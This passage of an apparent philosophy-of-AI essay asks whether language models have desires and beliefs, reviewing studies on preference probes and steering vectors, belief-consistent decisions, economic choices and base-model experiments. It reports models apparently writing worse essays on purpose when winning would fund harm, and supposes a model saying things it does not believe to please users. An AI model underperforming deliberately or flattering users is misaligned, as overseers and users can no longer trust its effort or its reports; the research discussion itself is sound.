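Even if another desire is stronger, the preferences should still affect behavior where that desire doesn't interfere. Zhou and Ackerman describe a possible example. Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. So a preference might affect what a model recommends but not how hard it works.

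The result for harmful outcomes looks more like the effect of a desire. A person who didn't want to fund something terrible, and believed that winning would fund it, might well write a worse essay on purpose. But post-training also teaches models to hold back when a request involves harm, so the mere mention of something harmful might make their writing worse, whatever they believe about the effects of winning. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling the model that the sponsor will fund the harmful project only if the essay loses. A model that wanted to prevent the project should then write a better essay than usual, while a model that was only reacting to the harmful words should still write a worse one.

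### A signal of preference inside the model

Success semantics requires a desire to be an internal state, and the writing test did not examine the models' internal states. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues looked for such a state in two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They showed each model pairs of tasks, ranging from maths problems to harmful requests, and had it choose one to complete. This is closer to action than answering a survey is, because the choice determines what the model does next.

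After fitting a ranking to these choices, the researchers trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations as it read the task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The probe's weights define a direction in the model's activations, which they call the preference vector.

To test whether this direction affects choice, they added a vector along it to Gemma's activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. Gemma then chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose the same task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. So Gemma has an internal state that tracks its preferences and can control which task it chooses.

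The signal also changes with the character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma a conversation in which the assistant had already carried out either a harmful request or a harmless one on the same topic. The probe normally scored the harmful version 4.52 points lower, but when the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored it 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate text encoder did not show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation alone is unlikely to explain it.

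The evil character's preferences were slightly opposed to the assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15. Yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil character's preferences from Gemma's activations with a correlation of 0.24. This correlation is weak, but a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have produced a negative one. The same vector could also make the evil character choose a harmless task. Gemma therefore seems to use some of the same machinery for different characters' preferences, even when those preferences differ. This gives some support to attributing the desires to the characters rather than to a single agent behind them.

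The evidence is weaker for Qwen. Adding the vector did not control its choices, and the evil character narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless requests without reversing it. The assistant's probe also failed to predict the preferences of a version of Qwen that had become a sadist through further training. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the sharing they found in Gemma may be partly due to Gemma's smaller size.

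The preference vector may also not be a desire. In both models, it separated true statements from false ones, with an average gap of about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. This gap also reversed when Gemma played a compulsive liar. There is no obvious reason why a desire to do certain tasks would depend on whether a statement is true. Perhaps the vector marks whatever the current character would be willing to do or say. That would explain all of these results, but the vector would then be hard to classify as either a belief or a desire, and it might only be part of how the model predicts the character.

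A further experiment could show whether the vector works as a desire to do a task or only as an urge to pick it. The prompt could say that the model will have to do whichever task it does not name. If boosting a task then made the model name the other one, the vector would be combining with a belief about how to get the boosted task. If the model still named the boosted task, the vector would be more like an urge to take the bishop.

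### One degree of belief and thirteen decisions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied the same pairing, starting from belief. They asked whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could explain a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. Each case concerned whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

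The models received 16 prompts for each of 500 cases in each area. They had to estimate how likely something was in three of the prompts and make a decision in the other thirteen. Twelve of the decision prompts specified the stakes by giving a probability above which to act, stating how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other, or offering a bet.

These versions can describe the same problem. Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Someone who thinks the probability of disease is p can expect to gain:

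p × r − (1 − p)

This is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). If r is 4, one should bet when p is above 20%, and if r is 9, when p is above 10%. The same thresholds apply if missing a case of the disease is r times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. A model that gives a patient a 15% chance of having the disease should therefore order the test when r is 9 but not when r is 4.

The researchers inferred a degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions usually put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. They also worked well when the researchers fitted their formula to two of the areas and tested it on the third. Less capable models were much harder to predict, and often acted only at a higher level of confidence if the prompt described the decision as a bet.

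Success semantics leads us to expect this pattern from a believer. The same belief combines with different goals to produce different decisions, as the belief about the cookies did for the guest, the host and the parent. But the study measures how confident a model is in a statement the researchers chose, such as that the patient has the disease. It doesn't show what gives a state that content. The researchers also used the models' numerical estimates to decide which end of the scale meant "likely". If we swapped "likely" and "unlikely" throughout and supposed the models wanted to lose their bets, we would predict the same decisions. Because the researchers didn't look for a state inside the models that corresponds to the number, the results support interpretationism more directly than success semantics.

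In twelve of the decisions, the goal came from the prompt. The desire rule can allow this, as it could for the father in the chess text, if the prompt produces a state in the model that combines with its beliefs to guide the decision. The strongest models changed their decisions roughly as the stated payoffs required, so they must at least have represented those payoffs.

But a model could represent a goal without having it. A consultant can work out when a client should bet without caring whether the client wins. The consultant still wants to give good advice, and their reasoning can succeed or fail at satisfying that desire. A chat model may similarly want to give whatever answer the prompt calls for. If it does, that desire could help fix the content of its beliefs, even if the model never adopts the goal in the prompt. Post-training is meant to produce such a tendency, but pretraining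 is not. After a prompt about a patient and a bet, a base model might just describe another patient.

In each area, one decision had no stated payoffs. In Werewolf, for example, the model had to say whether it would vote to eliminate a given player if this were the last round. The game's rules give the model a general aim but don't specify how much worse it is to eliminate an innocent player than to let the werewolf escape. A model that votes to eliminate whenever its degree of belief is above 40% acts as if letting the werewolf escape is one and a half times as bad. In these decisions too, the strongest models came close to acting on a consistent threshold. These decisions give a model the most room in the study to show a preference of its own.

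### Doubts about agents built on language models

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how it may divide a job into parts, write the code, test it and change the plan when a test fails. This is much better evidence for a desire than a choice between "A" and "B", because the agent takes different steps depending on what it finds, just as Prema goes to the mug or the fridge depending on where she thinks the juice is. But Goldstein and Levinstein have three doubts about whether such an agent has desires.

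Their first reason for doubt is that the agent's goals come from the user's instructions. Such goals are compatible with success semantics, as are payoffs stated in a prompt. The case for desires would be weaker if the agent only followed steps that the user listed, because no goal would be needed to explain its behavior.

They also point out that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. A possible reply, which they discuss in connection with unstable behaviour, is that every session produces a different agent. An agent playing chess with you wants only to beat you, while another may want only to write a good poem. A short-lived desire is enough for success semantics, and a coding agent's goal can guide hundreds of actions in a single session.

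The remaining doubt comes from the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that post-training creates only shallow, prompt-sensitive tendencies. In his view, pretraining, post-training, and the developer's and user's instructions all influence an agent's behaviour, but nothing unifies these influences into a coherent set of goals.

Experiments on economic choices give this doubt some support. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money between themselves and someone else. Most chose a nearly even split, which suggests a stronger dislike of inequality than people typically show in experiments. But when the prompt framed the decision as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves.

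This change doesn't have to mean that the preference was shallow. Someone who cares about fairness may share a gift equally and still try to get a good exchange rate, because they don't think of the second situation as sharing. The desire could be the same in both cases but combine with a different belief about the situation. A different belief less easily explains why changing the prompt from the first person to the third also affected the models' choices. Cook and colleagues deny that language models want anything, on the grounds that they aren't sentient, but success semantics doesn't require sentience for desire.

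In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments. Every model was averse to risk, and their rankings were almost perfectly consistent. However, the strength of a preference could change if an option moved to a different place in the list, or if the researchers added a third option that was clearly worse than one of the first two. A preference like this can still guide an easy choice, but it is unreliable when two options are nearly equal.

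Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, could lie behind behaviour that looks unstable. A model that wanted to please people would say different things to different users, including some it did not believe. This goal would also explain why the models in the writing experiment responded to an appeal for effort but not to the outcomes they preferred. But almost any answer might please somebody, so to be convincing, the explanation would have to predict which answers a model will give. Finding an internal state that represents what the user would like would also help.

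### The missing experiment on base models

Zhou and Ackerman tested only post-trained models, and no published study seems to have measured preferences, effort and internal signals in both a base model and the assistant made from it. In the closest comparison, the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues, the assistant showed a preference between tasks but its base model typically did not.

A base model might nevertheless have a consistent ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' rankings become more alike as the models get more capable, and they suspect similar pretraining text is the reason. Researchers could test this on the OLMo 2 models, since Cook and colleagues note that the developers have released versions from several stages of training.

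Buchanan and Foster show how to read a preference directly from the scores a model gives to the possible next tokens, so base models don't need to follow instructions reliably for this purpose. The text can describe two options and end with "I choose Option". With ordinary sampling, the odds of "A" over "B" are e^(score of A − score of B), so a difference of 2 means the model favours A by about 7.4 to 1. These scores can always be treated as utilities, whatever produced them, so the researchers would still have to check that the choices form a consistent ranking.

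Even a consistent ranking would not show that a base model wanted anything. Most people would rather save 60 humans than a cockroach, so a good predictor of what people write should give that answer too. A test would therefore have to vary the speaker in the prompt, with speakers such as a nurse, a mercenary and a bored teenager. Researchers could then compare the model's choices with those of real people of each kind, to see whether it favours certain outcomes more than they do, whoever is speaking.

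Researchers would then have to test whether the preferences affect anything else. They could have the speaker enter an essay competition with a prize that the model ranks high or low, then change the rules in a later passage so that the losers get the prize. They could also look for a preference vector at each stage of training and test whether adding it changes the model's choices.

| Possible result | Most natural reading |
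|---|---|
| The model has a consistent ranking, but it affects nothing else | The model predicts what people say they prefer |
| The ranking changes with the speaker and guides what that speaker does | The characters have desires, if anything does |
| The model leans towards the same outcomes for every speaker, and acts to bring them about | The base model has a desire of its own |
| The preference vector controls choices only after post-training | Post-training created the mechanism |

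Researchers could check specifically for a desire for low loss by varying the speaker in the test with words A and B. A base model could output "I prefer predictable text" merely because a character would say that. If it wanted low loss, it would steer towards the more predictable passage for every speaker, including one who says they like surprises.
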